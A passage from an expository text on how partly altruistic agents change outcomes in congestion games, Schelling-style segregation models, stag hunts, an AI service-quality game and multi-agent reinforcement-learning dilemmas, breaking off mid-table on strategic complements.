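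The altruists lose nothing in these examples only because the wide road happens to take exactly as long as the crowded narrow road did before. Suppose the wide road takes 1.2 hours and the narrow one still takes $x$ hours. If all drivers are self-interested, each still needs an hour. With 40% altruists, the average drops to 0.84 hours, again the lowest possible, but the altruists now need 1.2 hours while the others need 0.6. If all the drivers were altruists and took turns on the wide road, each would average 0.84 hours over many trips, so everyone would gain. On these roads, modifying 40% of the drivers therefore reduces total delay as much as modifying all of them, but it leaves the altruists worse off.

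Bıyık and colleagues (2018), in *Altruistic Autonomy*, build this sacrifice into their model of parallel roads. They measure an automated car's altruism by how much extra delay its user will accept, and give an efficient algorithm that uses this willingness to minimise total delay. Their simulations showed improvements, but they did not test the method on real roads.

### When a few altruists change nothing

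The gain from the first altruists disappears if self-interested drivers already use both roads. If the wide road takes 0.8 hours, self-interested drivers split so that 80% are on the narrow road and everyone needs 0.8 hours. If 10% of the drivers become altruists and move permanently to the wide road, self-interested drivers leave the wide road for the narrow one until the narrow road again takes 0.8 hours. Each road then carries the same traffic as before, and nobody's delay has changed.

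This continues until altruists make up 20% of the traffic and no unmodified drivers are left on the wide road to take their places. Beyond that threshold, the average delay falls to 0.68 hours with 40% altruists and to the optimum of 0.64 hours with 60%. The altruists' delay stays at 0.8 hours throughout, so the change beyond the threshold is a Pareto improvement.

Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, studied such thresholds by asking what share of the traffic a network administrator must control to bring total delay below its level in the self-interested equilibrium. On Pigou's original roads any share is enough, but here it takes more than 20%. A designer who made only 5% of this traffic altruistic would measure no effect and might wrongly conclude that altruism doesn't work.

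Their question comes from older research on *Stackelberg routing*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. *The Impact of Stackelberg Routing in General Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2007) describes a version in which a central authority first routes a fraction of the traffic, and the remaining drivers then choose selfishly. One well-known strategy is to calculate the best flow for the whole network and send the controlled cars along its slowest routes, since selfish drivers will use the fast ones anyway. On Pigou's roads, this puts the controlled cars on the wide road, which altruists would choose voluntarily. Finding the best way to route the controlled cars is NP-hard, even for parallel roads with linear delays.

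A Stackelberg leader foresees how the other drivers will react, whereas an altruist in a congestion game responds only to the delays it finds. The leader never has to make matters worse, because it can always route its cars exactly as they would have gone selfishly. Yi and Wei show that, with convex delays (delays that rise at a constant or increasing rate as traffic grows), a fleet of altruists reaches the same equilibrium as a planner who optimises the fleet's routes centrally. But that result can't extend to a planner with a leader's foresight, because altruists without that foresight sometimes increase total delay.

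### A guarantee for parallel resources

On parallel resources, altruists are on safe ground. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for atomic games in which each player picks one resource, everyone has the same choices and delays rise linearly. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the players are full altruists and the rest are self-interested, then the total cost in any equilibrium without randomised choices is at most

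$$\frac{4 - 2\alpha}{3 - \alpha}$$

times the optimum. That is 1.33 with no altruists, 1.2 when half the players are altruists and 1 when all of them are. The reason is that a full altruist would leave a resource more crowded than it should be if moving lowered the total. Any resource that an altruist has chosen is therefore no fuller than in some optimal arrangement, and overcrowding can occur only where all the users are self-interested.

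Spreading the same amount of altruism evenly across all players gives a slightly better guarantee. Chen and colleagues restate a result by Caragiannis and colleagues that the worst case is $4/(3+w)$ when every player has altruism weight $w$. At $w = 1/2$ this is about 1.14, compared with 1.2 when half the players are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish.

Both guarantees fail if players choose at random. Suppose ten agents each send one job to one of ten identical servers, and each job takes $k$ seconds on a server with $k$ jobs. With one job per server, the total is 10 seconds. If every agent instead picks a server at random, each job shares its server with 0.9 others on average, and the expected total is 19 seconds. Chen and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium whatever the agents' altruism weights, since an agent that doesn't know where the others are going can't do better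 by favouring one server. The same failure to coordinate caused altruists to duplicate one another's effort in the volunteer's dilemma.

### How altruists can slow traffic down

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, compares mixed traffic with the same traffic when every driver is self-interested. His worst case needs only three parallel roads. With linear delays and equal numbers of altruists and unmodified drivers, it looks like this:

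| Road | Delay | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | Everyone |
| 2 | $2x$ hours | Everyone |
| 3 | 1 hour | Only the half that stays unmodified |

Suppose road 3 is closed to automated cars, which make up half the traffic. If everyone is self-interested, the automated cars take road 2 and the other cars take road 3. With this split, each road takes an hour, so the average is one hour, and no other arrangement has a lower average.

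If the restricted half becomes altruistic, those drivers may as well move to road 1 to relieve road 2. The marginal cost of road 2 is $4x$, which is 2 when half the traffic is on it, the same as the marginal cost of road 1. Unmodified drivers then move from road 3 to fill road 2 again, and they still need an hour. The altruists now need two hours, so the average travel time rises from 1 hour to 1.5 and no one benefits.

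This outcome depends on ties, since the altruists would be equally content to stay on road 2. But the harm can also occur without ties. If road 1 takes 1.9 hours, the altruists strictly prefer it when road 2 is half full. The bad outcome is then the only equilibrium, with an average of 1.45 hours. Making all the drivers altruistic, while keeping road 3 closed to the same half, would bring the average back to 1 hour. On this network, the designer should therefore make either all the drivers altruistic or none of them.

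Brown proves that nothing worse can happen within a broad class of networks. He assumes that all traffic has the same start and destination, that delays are convex, and that the network is *series-parallel*, meaning that one can build it up by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Each type of driver may have its own set of permitted routes. If delays are polynomials of degree at most $p$, the ratio of total delay with altruists to total delay without them is at most

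$$1 + p \times \min(\text{share of altruists}, \text{share of unmodified drivers})$$

and for every combination some network reaches this limit.

| Degree of delays | Price of anarchy, all self-interested | Largest harm, 10% altruists | Largest harm, 50% altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 1.33 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic, which was also the ideal share on Pigou's roads. At that share, the harm exceeds the price of anarchy in each row, and this is what Brown means by calling partial altruism worse than complete selfishness. If delays can rise arbitrarily steeply, the harm has no upper limit for any mixed population.

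Unmodified drivers as a group are never worse off in such networks, a result from Sekar and colleagues that Brown uses in his proof. Any net harm therefore falls on the altruists. A designer who counts only the welfare of unmodified drivers would see no problem with the three-road example, even though half the travellers take twice as long with no benefit to anyone.

### Conditions that rule out harm

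*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) proves that replacing self-interested drivers with full altruists never increases total delay if the network is series-parallel, every driver may use every physically possible route, and delays are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. The result holds for any starting share of altruists and any increase in that share, so a designer can add altruistic cars gradually without increasing total delay at any step.

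The condition about possible routes is easy to overlook. In one of Hill and Brown's examples, two units of traffic either pass through two stages or take a bypass around both. The delays below reproduce the totals they report. At each stage, drivers choose between a congestible link with delay $x$ and a fixed link with delay 1, but nobody may take both fixed links. The bypass has a delay of 3.

Self-interested drivers use one congestible link and one fixed link each. Each congestible link carries one unit of traffic, every driver has a delay of 2, and the total delay is 4. When half the drivers become altruists, they count the marginal cost of a congestible link and a fixed link together as $2 + 1 = 3$, the same as the bypass. They take the bypass to make room for the others. The unmodified drivers then use both congestible links, which again carry one unit each. Their delay is still 2, but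 the altruists' is 3, so the total rises to 5. If the route with both fixed links were open, the altruists could take it at a delay of 2, and the total would stay at 4.

This is related to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network makes everyone slower. A rule that forbids one turn can create the same structure in an otherwise harmless network. Real cities also contain networks that are not series-parallel, and Brown notes that altruists can do harm in some of them even if every driver is allowed to use every route.

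According to Yi and Wei, Brown and Marden showed that any altruistic rule that ignores the network's layout must increase total delay on some networks if it reduces it on others. A weight below 1 can limit these increases, but it also reduces the gains where altruism works. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (2021) works out this kind of compromise for motorway entrances, deriving how many altruistic vehicles are needed on the main road, and how altruistic they should be, to reduce total delay. If the vehicles can measure the delay they cause others only imprecisely, the paper recommends the weight that minimizes worst-case delay.

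### From worst cases to ordinary traffic

Brown's limit of 1.5 or 3 is the highest ratio across all networks in a class, so it does not mean that altruistic cars would typically increase delays by 50% or 200%. He reaches the limit by choosing the delays and the closed road to fit the share of altruists. On a real network, which was not designed this way, the same altruistic cars might reduce delay or make no difference.

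The limit also depends on how steep the delays are at traffic levels that can actually occur. Traffic engineers often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, which Yi and Wei also adopt:

$$t_0\left(1 + \theta\left(\frac{f}{m}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $t_0$ is the travel time on an empty road, $f$ the traffic and $m$ the road's capacity. With the common values $\theta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 4$, this is a polynomial of degree 4, for which the table above gives a worst case of 3. On a road filled exactly to capacity, however, the travel time is $1.15\,t_0$ and the marginal cost is $1.75\,t_0$, a ratio of only 1.52. Brown's general formula for an even split is $(1+\gamma)/2$, where $\gamma$ is the largest ratio of marginal cost to travel time. So if every road could carry all the traffic without exceeding its capacity, the harm is at most 26%. The limit rises back towards 3 when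 roads are heavily overloaded, but the potential gain is also greatest then.

Yi and Wei therefore study one given network and derive conditions on its delays under which fully altruistic cars reduce total delay, increase it or leave it unchanged. They also prove that total delay in equilibrium is unique if the delay functions are like the one above and access to the roads is equal. An engineer who knows the network could then calculate how a planned fleet would change total delay without having to predict which equilibrium the drivers will reach.

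Automated cars can also help by how they drive, not only by which route they take. On a busy road, small speed changes can grow into waves in which cars repeatedly stop and start. Yi and Wei cite early research in which a single automated car damped these waves in the traffic around it. One car can therefore benefit everyone nearby, as in the tasks that need only a few contributors. This is limited evidence for altruism, because a smoother trip also benefits the car's own passengers. Whether the car gives anything up depends on how large a gap it must leave in front and how many other drivers cut into it.

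### Harm outside traffic

Congestion is not necessary for a mixed population to do worse than a selfish one. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* considers large populations whose members either cooperate or defect. Let $u$ be the share that cooperates. The paper's requirement that the welfare function be convex means that average welfare, drawn against $u$, has the shape of a valley, or of one side of it. Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

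| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 21 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 22 | 20 |

Average welfare is $18u^2 - 17u + 20$, where $u$ is the fraction of agents who cooperate. It is 20 when everyone defects and 21 when everyone cooperates, but only about 16 when 47% cooperate. A few cooperators lower the average because they lose far more against defectors than the defectors gain.

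If fewer than 47% of the agents are altruists, they defect like everyone else because cooperating would lower welfare, which stays at 20. With a larger share of altruists, there is also an equilibrium at the bottom of the dip in welfare, where one more cooperator makes no difference to welfare and so no altruist has a reason to change. Welfare there is 20% lower than without altruists. The cooperators average about 10.4 each, while the defectors get 20.9, slightly more than they would without altruists.

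The algebra is correct, but this equilibrium is fragile. If a few more agents happen to cooperate, the next altruist raises welfare by cooperating too, and if a few happen to stop, the next altruist raises welfare by defecting. Altruists who adjust step by step would therefore move away from this point of lowest welfare, toward either more cooperation or less. The paper considers the worst equilibrium that exists, which is a sensible way to find out when harm is impossible but doesn't give a good estimate of how often harm will happen.

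When the welfare function is concave, with a peak instead of a valley, altruists can't reduce welfare. In the paper's other example, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 1. Average welfare rises from 2 with no altruists to a maximum of 3.125 when 75% of the population are altruists. Additional altruists then defect to keep it there, much as the surplus altruists on Pigou's roads take the narrow road. The altruists' own average doesn't get back to 2 until they make up half the population. When they make up a quarter, it is 1.5.

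### Agents large enough to matter

In nonatomic traffic with convex delays, making everyone fully altruistic always leads to an optimum. That guarantee disappears when each agent is large enough to change the delays and uses several resources at once. For linear delays and a common weight $w$, the worst-case price of anarchy is

$$\frac{5 + 4w}{2 + w}$$

Caragiannis and colleagues found this formula, and Chen and colleagues extended it to more general kinds of equilibrium. The formula's value rises from 2.5 with self-interested players to 3 at $w = 1$, so more altruism gives a weaker guarantee.

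Chen and colleagues also construct a small game that reaches the limit. At $w = 1$, the game is like one with three companies, each with a large server that takes 2 hours per user and a small server that takes 1 hour per user. If two users share a large server, for example, each takes 4 hours. A company can run its work either on its own two servers or on the large servers of both other companies and the small server of one of them.

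If all three use their own servers, each needs 3 hours and the total is 9. If all three use the others' servers, every large server has two users, each company needs $4 + 4 + 1 = 9$ hours, and the total is 27. A company that returned alone to its own servers would find them partly occupied and need 8 hours, while the other two would need one hour more between them. A self-interested company would return to save the hour. A full altruist sees no improvement in the total and may stay where it is. The bad arrangement survives because each altruist is considerate towards agents that should not be on its servers in the first place. (The altruist is only indifferent here, but with large servers that take 1.8 hours per user it would strictly prefer to stay.)

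In this game, a mixed population is safer than a fully altruistic one. If one of the three companies is self-interested, it returns to its own servers. The second company can then reduce the total from 27 to 21 by returning as well, and the third reduces it to 9 by doing the same. This outcome is then the only equilibrium without randomised choices, whereas three altruists may end up at either 9 or 27.

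That advantage is specific to the example. Chen and colleagues prove a general upper limit of 7 for groups that contain both full altruists and self-interested players, much higher than the limit for either kind alone. They give matching examples only for players with equal weights. Mixed groups can also be harder to predict. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* shows that adding altruists can remove the usual guarantee of an equilibrium without randomised choices, although the guarantee still holds when delays are linear.

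Altruism can still help among large players. The *best* equilibrium improves as altruism grows. With linear delays, its total delay is at most $2/(1+w)$ times the optimum, a bound that falls to 1 at $w = 1$. So altruism helps if a designer can steer the agents to a good equilibrium and may hurt if they are left to find one themselves. Sometimes one altruist is enough to help. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) analyses a two-user network in which the selfish equilibrium has extremely long delays, and sufficient altruism in one user creates an equilibrium with moderate delays.

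The risk is greatest when agents share a fixed cost. Suppose ten agents use a facility that costs 20, so each pays 2, and another facility could serve all of them for a total of 1. A self-interested agent would switch even if it had to pay the whole cost of 1 itself. An agent with $w = 1/2$ would also save 1 by switching, but the other nine would then pay 20 between them instead of 18. It counts that increase of 2 as 1, which cancels its own saving, so it has no reason to leave first. All ten can therefore stay and pay twenty times as much as necessary.

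## Moving a group out of a bad equilibrium

In the last example, altruism kept ten agents in a facility that self-interested agents would have left. In other games, self-interest keeps a group in a bad equilibrium, and a few altruists can move it to a better one. If several agents have to move before any of them gains, no self-interested agent will go first. An altruist might, and once enough altruists have moved, the others can follow out of self-interest.

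### A city with overcrowded blocks

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of how people choose where to live, in which a city can end up segregated even though all its residents prefer mixed areas. Jensen, Matreux and colleagues (2018), in *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model*, use a version in which residents care only about how crowded their block is. Agents occupy 40% of the sites in a city of many equal blocks. An agent's utility, which is its material payoff here, depends on the share $\rho$ of sites in its block that are occupied:

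$$u(\rho) = \begin{cases} 2\rho & \text{if } \rho \leq 1/2 \\ 2(1-\rho) & \text{if } \rho > 1/2 \end{cases}$$

Utility is 1 in a half-full block and close to 0 in a block that is nearly empty or completely full. At each step, the model picks a random agent and a random free site in another block. An egoist moves there only if its own utility would rise. An altruist has $w = 1$ and moves only if the total utility of all agents would rise. The process ends when no agent would move.

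In a city with 8,000 agents and 100 blocks of 200 sites each, the best arrangement has 80 half-full blocks and 20 empty ones, which gives everyone a utility of 1. This is an equilibrium for egoists, since nobody can do better than 1, but egoists who start out scattered at random don't reach it.

For example, if one block has 96 residents and another has 102, residents of the emptier block have a utility of 0.96. One of them would have 0.97 as the 103rd resident of the fuller block, so it moves. That lowers utility in the block it left to 0.95, which gives the next resident a reason to leave too. Slightly underfilled blocks empty out in this way, and their residents crowd into the others.

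Jensen and colleagues calculate where this stops. Imagine that the residents of a block had moved in one at a time, and add up the utility each found on arrival. Summed over all blocks, this quantity rises with every move an egoist makes, by exactly the amount the egoist gains. For a block that is more than half full, it comes to

$$2 - \rho - \frac{1}{2\rho}$$

per resident, which is highest at $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The egoists therefore end up in about 57 blocks that are 71% full, with a utility of only 0.586 each, while 43 blocks stand empty. The first egoist to move into an empty block would have a utility of 0.01 there. At least 59 of them would have to move together to be better off.

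An altruist will leave a block that is 70% full, even for an empty one, because the move raises total utility. The altruist loses its own utility of 0.6, but its neighbours gain 1.4 between them. In a sparse block, each newcomer raises the utility of those already there, so the altruists leave the crowded blocks and gather in a single sparse one.

Once 58 altruists live in a sparse block, an egoist gains by joining them, and other egoists follow. When the block is half full, the altruists move to another sparse block and repeat the process, drawing more egoists out of the crowded blocks each time. The table applies Jensen and colleagues' formulas to the city of 8,000.

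| Altruists | Share of population | Average utility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.59 |
| 80 | 1% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.25% | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 100% | about 1 |

The simulations match the formulas. As on the roads, making too few agents altruistic has no effect. Above the threshold, 100 altruists raise total utility by about 3,300, or 33 per altruist, in a model where no agent can have a utility above 1. Jensen and colleagues compare the altruists to a catalyst because the process doesn't use them up.

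The paper describes the share of altruists needed as infinitesimal, which is true only because the share shrinks as the city grows. The number needed is always half a block's worth, here 100, whether the city has 100 blocks or 10,000, and a single altruist would change nothing.

With 100 altruists, the final state is a Pareto improvement that also benefits the altruists, since they too end up in half-full blocks. Before reaching that state, however, they live in nearly empty blocks with a utility close to 0. Jensen and colleagues warn against applying the model directly to real cities, where people anticipate what others will do and disagree about what the social optimum is.

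### A city where altruists are in the way

The altruists can only do this if they can move freely between blocks. *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks* (Su, Xiong and Zhang, 2020) kept the utility function and the rules for moving but arranged the blocks in a star. Agents can move between the central block and any outer block, but not directly between outer blocks.

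In this city, egoists reach the optimum by themselves. They first crowd into the centre, then move out to outer blocks that still have residents, while people in the emptiest outer blocks move to the centre. One block after another empties, and the density of the rest slowly rises. With 100 blocks, this stops when about 20 are empty and the other 80 are just over half full, which brings average utility to almost 1.

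Altruists interfere with this process. An altruist in a sparse outer block can move only to the centre, which is more than half full, so moving there would lower total utility. The altruist therefore stays, and its block never empties. Average utility falls linearly as the share of altruists grows. If everyone is an altruist, hardly anyone moves after the centre is half full, and average utility is about 0.8, the value for blocks that are still 40% full.

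These altruists get stuck because they look only one move ahead. Going from a sparse outer block through the centre to a fuller outer block would raise the total, but the first step lowers it. An altruist that could plan two moves ahead would not get stuck here. Software designers can build such planning into an agent more easily than anyone could instil it in the residents of a city.

The star is also an unusual layout. Su and colleagues added random links between outer blocks and found that egoists stop reaching the optimum once each outer block has about one such link on average. Adding all the links produces the city that Jensen and colleagues studied. Su and colleagues simulated the intermediate layouts with egoists only, so their results don't show when altruists begin to help.

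### Agents who sometimes choose badly

Both models assume that agents never move by mistake and that blocks have fixed borders. Garnier-Brun, Zakine and Benzaquen (2025), in *Hydrodynamics of Cooperation and Self-Interest in a Two-Population Occupation Model*, drop both assumptions. Their agents respond to the density of the area around them and prefer it to be half full. If a move would raise an agent's objective by $\Delta$, the agent makes it with probability

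$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

where $T$ measures how noisy decisions are. At $T = 0.04$, an agent accepts an improvement of 0.1 about 92% of the time. At $T = 0.14$, it does so only 67% of the time.

With little noise, egoists again form clusters that are too dense, even when the grid is half full and spreading out evenly would suit everyone. In one simulation, the researchers let egoists form such clusters on a 200-by-200 grid, then turned 12% of the egoists into altruists. The altruists collected at the edges of the clusters, and the dense areas gradually spread out. The researchers compare the altruists to surfactants, substances like soap that collect at the boundary between two liquids. The effect Jensen and colleagues found therefore doesn't depend on fixed blocks or perfect decisions.

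When decisions are noisier, altruists help in a different way. If only about a quarter of the grid is occupied, agents are better off in clusters, but random moves keep breaking these up, and altruists help hold them together. However, in the simulation that shows this, half the population was altruistic, and the altruists had no particular place in the clusters. A small minority of altruists has its outsized effect only when decisions are fairly reliable.

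Garnier-Brun and colleagues also tried a single population in which every agent acts altruistically some of the time. At low noise, this works much worse than having the same share of permanent altruists, because occasional altruists don't collect at the edges where they are needed. A designer who can choose between the two therefore has a reason to concentrate altruism in a few agents.

### Two hunters

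Even two agents can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3, whatever the other does. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium with a total of 8, but so is both hunting hare, with a total of 6.

Let $p$ be the probability that a hunter assigns to its partner choosing stag. A selfish hunter expects $4p$ from stag and 3 from hare, so it hunts stag only if $p$ is above 3/4. For a hunter with $w = 1$, what counts is the expected total:

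$$\text{stag: } 8p + 3(1-p) \qquad \text{hare: } 3p + 6(1-p)$$

Stag is better for the altruist if $p$ is above 3/8, or above $3/(4(1+w))$ for any weight $w$. The altruist takes the risk at a lower $p$ than a selfish agent would because joining a partner who is hunting stag saves that partner from getting nothing.

At $w = 1$, the bad equilibrium still exists. An altruist who is certain that its partner will hunt hare does the same, since hunting stag alone would lower the total from 6 to 3. Altruism helps by making it more likely that the hunters find their way to the better equilibrium. Suppose they play repeatedly, each does what seems best given its current belief, and each raises or lowers that belief according to what the partner just did. If both beliefs start above the relevant thresholds, both hunt stag and grow more confident. If both start below, the hunters settle on hare. When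 one starts above and the other below, the result depends on how quickly each learns. If every starting belief between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chances are:

| Altruists with $w = 1$ | Certain to reach stag | Certain to settle on hare | Depends on learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both | 39% | 14% | 47% |

One altruist halves the chance of certain failure. A second halves it again, so by this measure modifying both is clearly better.

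### Training one learner

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) prove a general version of this result. The more weight either player gives to its partner's payoff, the larger the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. If one player gives enough weight, learning can settle only on joint hunting. In the game above, that player would have to care only about its partner's payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer caution that, in more complicated games, an agent close to this extreme may learn behaviour that is bad for both its own payoff and the total payoff.

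They therefore used learners that were either selfish or prosocial, meaning that they weighted both players' payoffs equally ($w = 1$). A reinforcement learner tries actions and gradually repeats those that bring more reward. The learners played a stag hunt in which joint hunting was worth 2 and foraging 1, and the researchers varied how badly a lone hunter fared. Pairs of selfish learners did poorly when a lone hunter fared badly. Making one of them prosocial often led the pair to joint hunting, though not always, and was almost as effective as making both prosocial.

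That is a better result for a single altruist than the table suggests, because the table counts only the cases that are certain from the start, and the learners evidently ended up hunting the stag in many of the others. Peysakhovich and Lerer also found that one prosocial learner helped in several two-player grid games and an Atari game, where the agents had to learn long sequences of moves.

The prosocial agent's owner gains too. Each pair of learners ended up either always hunting or always playing safe, so whatever made joint hunting more likely also raised the prosocial agent's own long-run payoff. Even an owner who cares only about their own results may therefore have a reason to make their agent prosocial in a stag hunt, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the owner always lost by doing so.

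With five players, the benefit was less reliable. In one version, each agent chose a single action and played it against every agent it was linked to. Making the central agent prosocial had a large effect when the links formed a star, but even several prosocial agents could fail to help when every agent was linked to every other.

They might not help in a "weak-link" game either. Here each of five players chooses an effort level from 0 to 5 and receives

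$$A \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - (\text{own effort})$$

If $A = 2$ and everyone is at the same level, a selfish player will try one level higher only if the chance that all four others do so is above 1/2. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 84% likely to move up. If one of the four is an altruist that is sure to raise its effort, each of the other three must still be at least 79% likely to do so. One altruist makes little difference to this threshold because the result depends on the least cooperative member of the group.

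### Two agents that are almost perfectly aligned

In a stag hunt or a weak-link game, a good equilibrium exists and the problem is to reach it. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game with no good equilibrium, even though both agents want nearly the same thing as their users. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service equals that of its weaker part, and users care only about the quality of the whole. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus any private bonus. The agent that chose the lower quality gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they chose the same quality.

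If both choose 7, each gets $7 + 2 = 9$. But an agent that drops to 6 gets $6 + 4 = 10$, while the other gets 6. The other agent then does better by dropping to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each agent 2 and the users nothing. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* presents a larger version with qualities from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The agents could get 111 each, but in equilibrium they each get 11.

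Without the bonus in its objective, the first agent cares only about the quality of the service. Choosing 7 is then always at least as good for it as any other choice. The second agent's best reply to 7 is 6, so the quality of the service rises from 0 to 6. With the payoffs Conitzer and Oesterheld define, the best equilibria compare as follows.

| Agents without the private incentive | First agent | Second agent | Quality for users |
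|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First only | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Modifying one agent is a Pareto improvement and achieves most of what modifying both would. It is also an example of altruism at $w = 1$, because the two bonuses always add up to 4, so an agent that maximises total welfare maximises only quality.

However, an altruist with a weight even slightly below 1 does not help. If the second agent chooses 6, the first can lower its choice from 7 to 6 without affecting quality and take 2 units of the bonus from the second. It does so because it prefers to have those units itself. The second agent then drops to 5, the first follows, and this continues until both are at 0 again.

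Even at $w = 1$, the good result isn't guaranteed. If the second agent chooses 0, the first can't affect quality, so it is indifferent and may choose 0 too. The old equilibrium therefore remains. A designer can remove it by having the first agent choose the higher quality whenever it is indifferent, or by fixing its choice at 7.

None of this works if two agents keep their private incentive. In a three-agent version of the service, the bonus goes to whichever agent chooses the lowest quality and is shared in a tie. If the first agent always chooses 7, the other two still undercut each other, as in the original game, and quality falls to 0. The first agent can't stop them, because its high quality has no effect on the minimum. With ten agents, a designer would have to modify nine. The size of the private incentive matters less than the number of agents that have it. Conitzer and Oesterheld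 point out that, with enough quality levels, the agents can be arbitrarily close to perfect alignment and still end up at the lowest quality.

### Learning agents in longer games

Researchers have also tested social preferences in games that last hundreds of steps and involve a conflict of interest. Two of the most common, Harvest and Cleanup, simulate apple gathering. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few other apples are left nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns no reward. In both games, agents can also fine one another by giving up a little of their own reward.

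Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents, some or all of which disliked inequality. An agent with reward $r_i$ in a group of $N$ maximised

$$r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

with rewards averaged over recent steps. The term with $\alpha$ works like envy of those who have more, and the term with $\beta$ like guilt towards those who have less.

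In Harvest, a single envious agent among five was enough to improve the group's results substantially. Envious agents fine those who take too many apples, so overharvesting immediately stops being worthwhile. Without the fines, the others would have to learn from the orchard's collapse, which comes much later. Five guilty agents achieved only a small improvement in this game. In Cleanup, guilt helped when enough agents had it, but envy did not.

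The envious agent is not an altruist, though. The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. When the agent is behind all four others, this $\alpha$ puts a weight of about −0.2 on each of their rewards, which is mild spite. When it is ahead of all of them, this $\beta$ gives an altruism weight of only 0.01. So the best evidence from these games that one modified agent can be enough comes from an agent that punishes others, and it should not be counted in favour of altruism.

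McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, compared mixed and uniform groups more directly. They gave learning agents different preferences about how rewards should be divided between themselves and others. In two games, agents trained in mixed populations performed and generalised better than agents trained in uniform ones. This is evidence for varying agents' preferences, which isn't quite the same as adding a few altruists to a selfish majority.

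Other experiments show why making every learner fully altruistic can go wrong. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup. When both agents were fully altruistic, maximising their joint reward, one cleaned and the other collected the apples in all ten runs. Selfish pairs divided the work in the same way. The average reward per step was 0.12 for selfish pairs, 0.18 for fully altruistic pairs and 0.31 for pairs that combined concern for the other agent with a preference for equal rewards. In nine of ten runs, both members of these last pairs cleaned.

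Xu, Braud and colleagues found a similar problem with seven agents in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026). When all seven maximised the plain sum of rewards, only two learned to harvest, while the other five cleaned the river or did nothing. The group collected about 40 apples per episode. A fully altruistic learner is rewarded for every apple that anyone picks, whatever it was doing at the time, so it has trouble learning which of its own actions helped.

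Xu and colleagues then replaced each reward with its logarithm, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little. Fully altruistic agents now collected about 120 apples as a group, the lowest total of all the levels of altruism tested. The group did better when all agents gave the others a weight of 0.2, and better still at 0.7. These results are preliminary, since training lasted only 300,000 steps, far fewer than in Willis and colleagues' experiments. With a second learning method, a weight of 0.5 did best, but training was so unstable that the researchers found the results hard to interpret.

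In theory, full altruism should do at least as well as a weight of 0.7 if the agents can find the best joint behaviour. The difference arises because this behaviour is hard to learn, and better training methods might remove it. Until they do, a mixed group could have an advantage, because its selfish members can still tell which of their actions increased their reward. Neither experiment tested this. Xu and colleagues gave all seven agents the same weight, and Wei and colleagues left mixed groups to future work.

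## How self-interested agents respond to altruists

Making one agent altruistic also changes what the other agents have reason to do. In the ten-agent public goods game, the unmodified agents ignored the altruists and kept their units. On some roads, self-interested agents filled the space altruists had left, and in Schelling's city they followed altruists into emptier blocks. These responses can undo or multiply the good an altruist does, and they often determine whether the altruist itself ends up better off.

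Two agents' actions are *strategic complements* if more effort by one increases the other's benefit from extra effort, and *strategic substitutes* if it reduces that benefit. Hunting stag is an example of complements, because it is worthwhile only if the partner does it too. Restarting a failed server is an example of substitutes, because once one agent does it, nobody else needs to.

### One example of each

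Suppose two agents maintain a shared software library. An agent that puts in effort $x$ while the other puts in $y$ receives

$$x - \frac{x^2}{2} + 0.4xy$$

The last term makes the efforts complements, since each unit of one agent's work is worth more when the other works harder. A self-interested agent does best with an effort of $1 + 0.4y$, where $y$ is the other agent's effort. Two such agents settle at 1.667 each.

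An altruist with $w = 0.25$ also counts a quarter of what its work adds to the other agent's payoff, so its best effort is $1 + 0.5y$, where $y$ is the other agent's effort. It raises its effort to 1.875, and the unmodified agent responds by raising its own to 1.75.

| Altruists with $w = 0.25$ | Each altruist's payoff | Each unmodified agent's payoff | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.389 | 2.78 |
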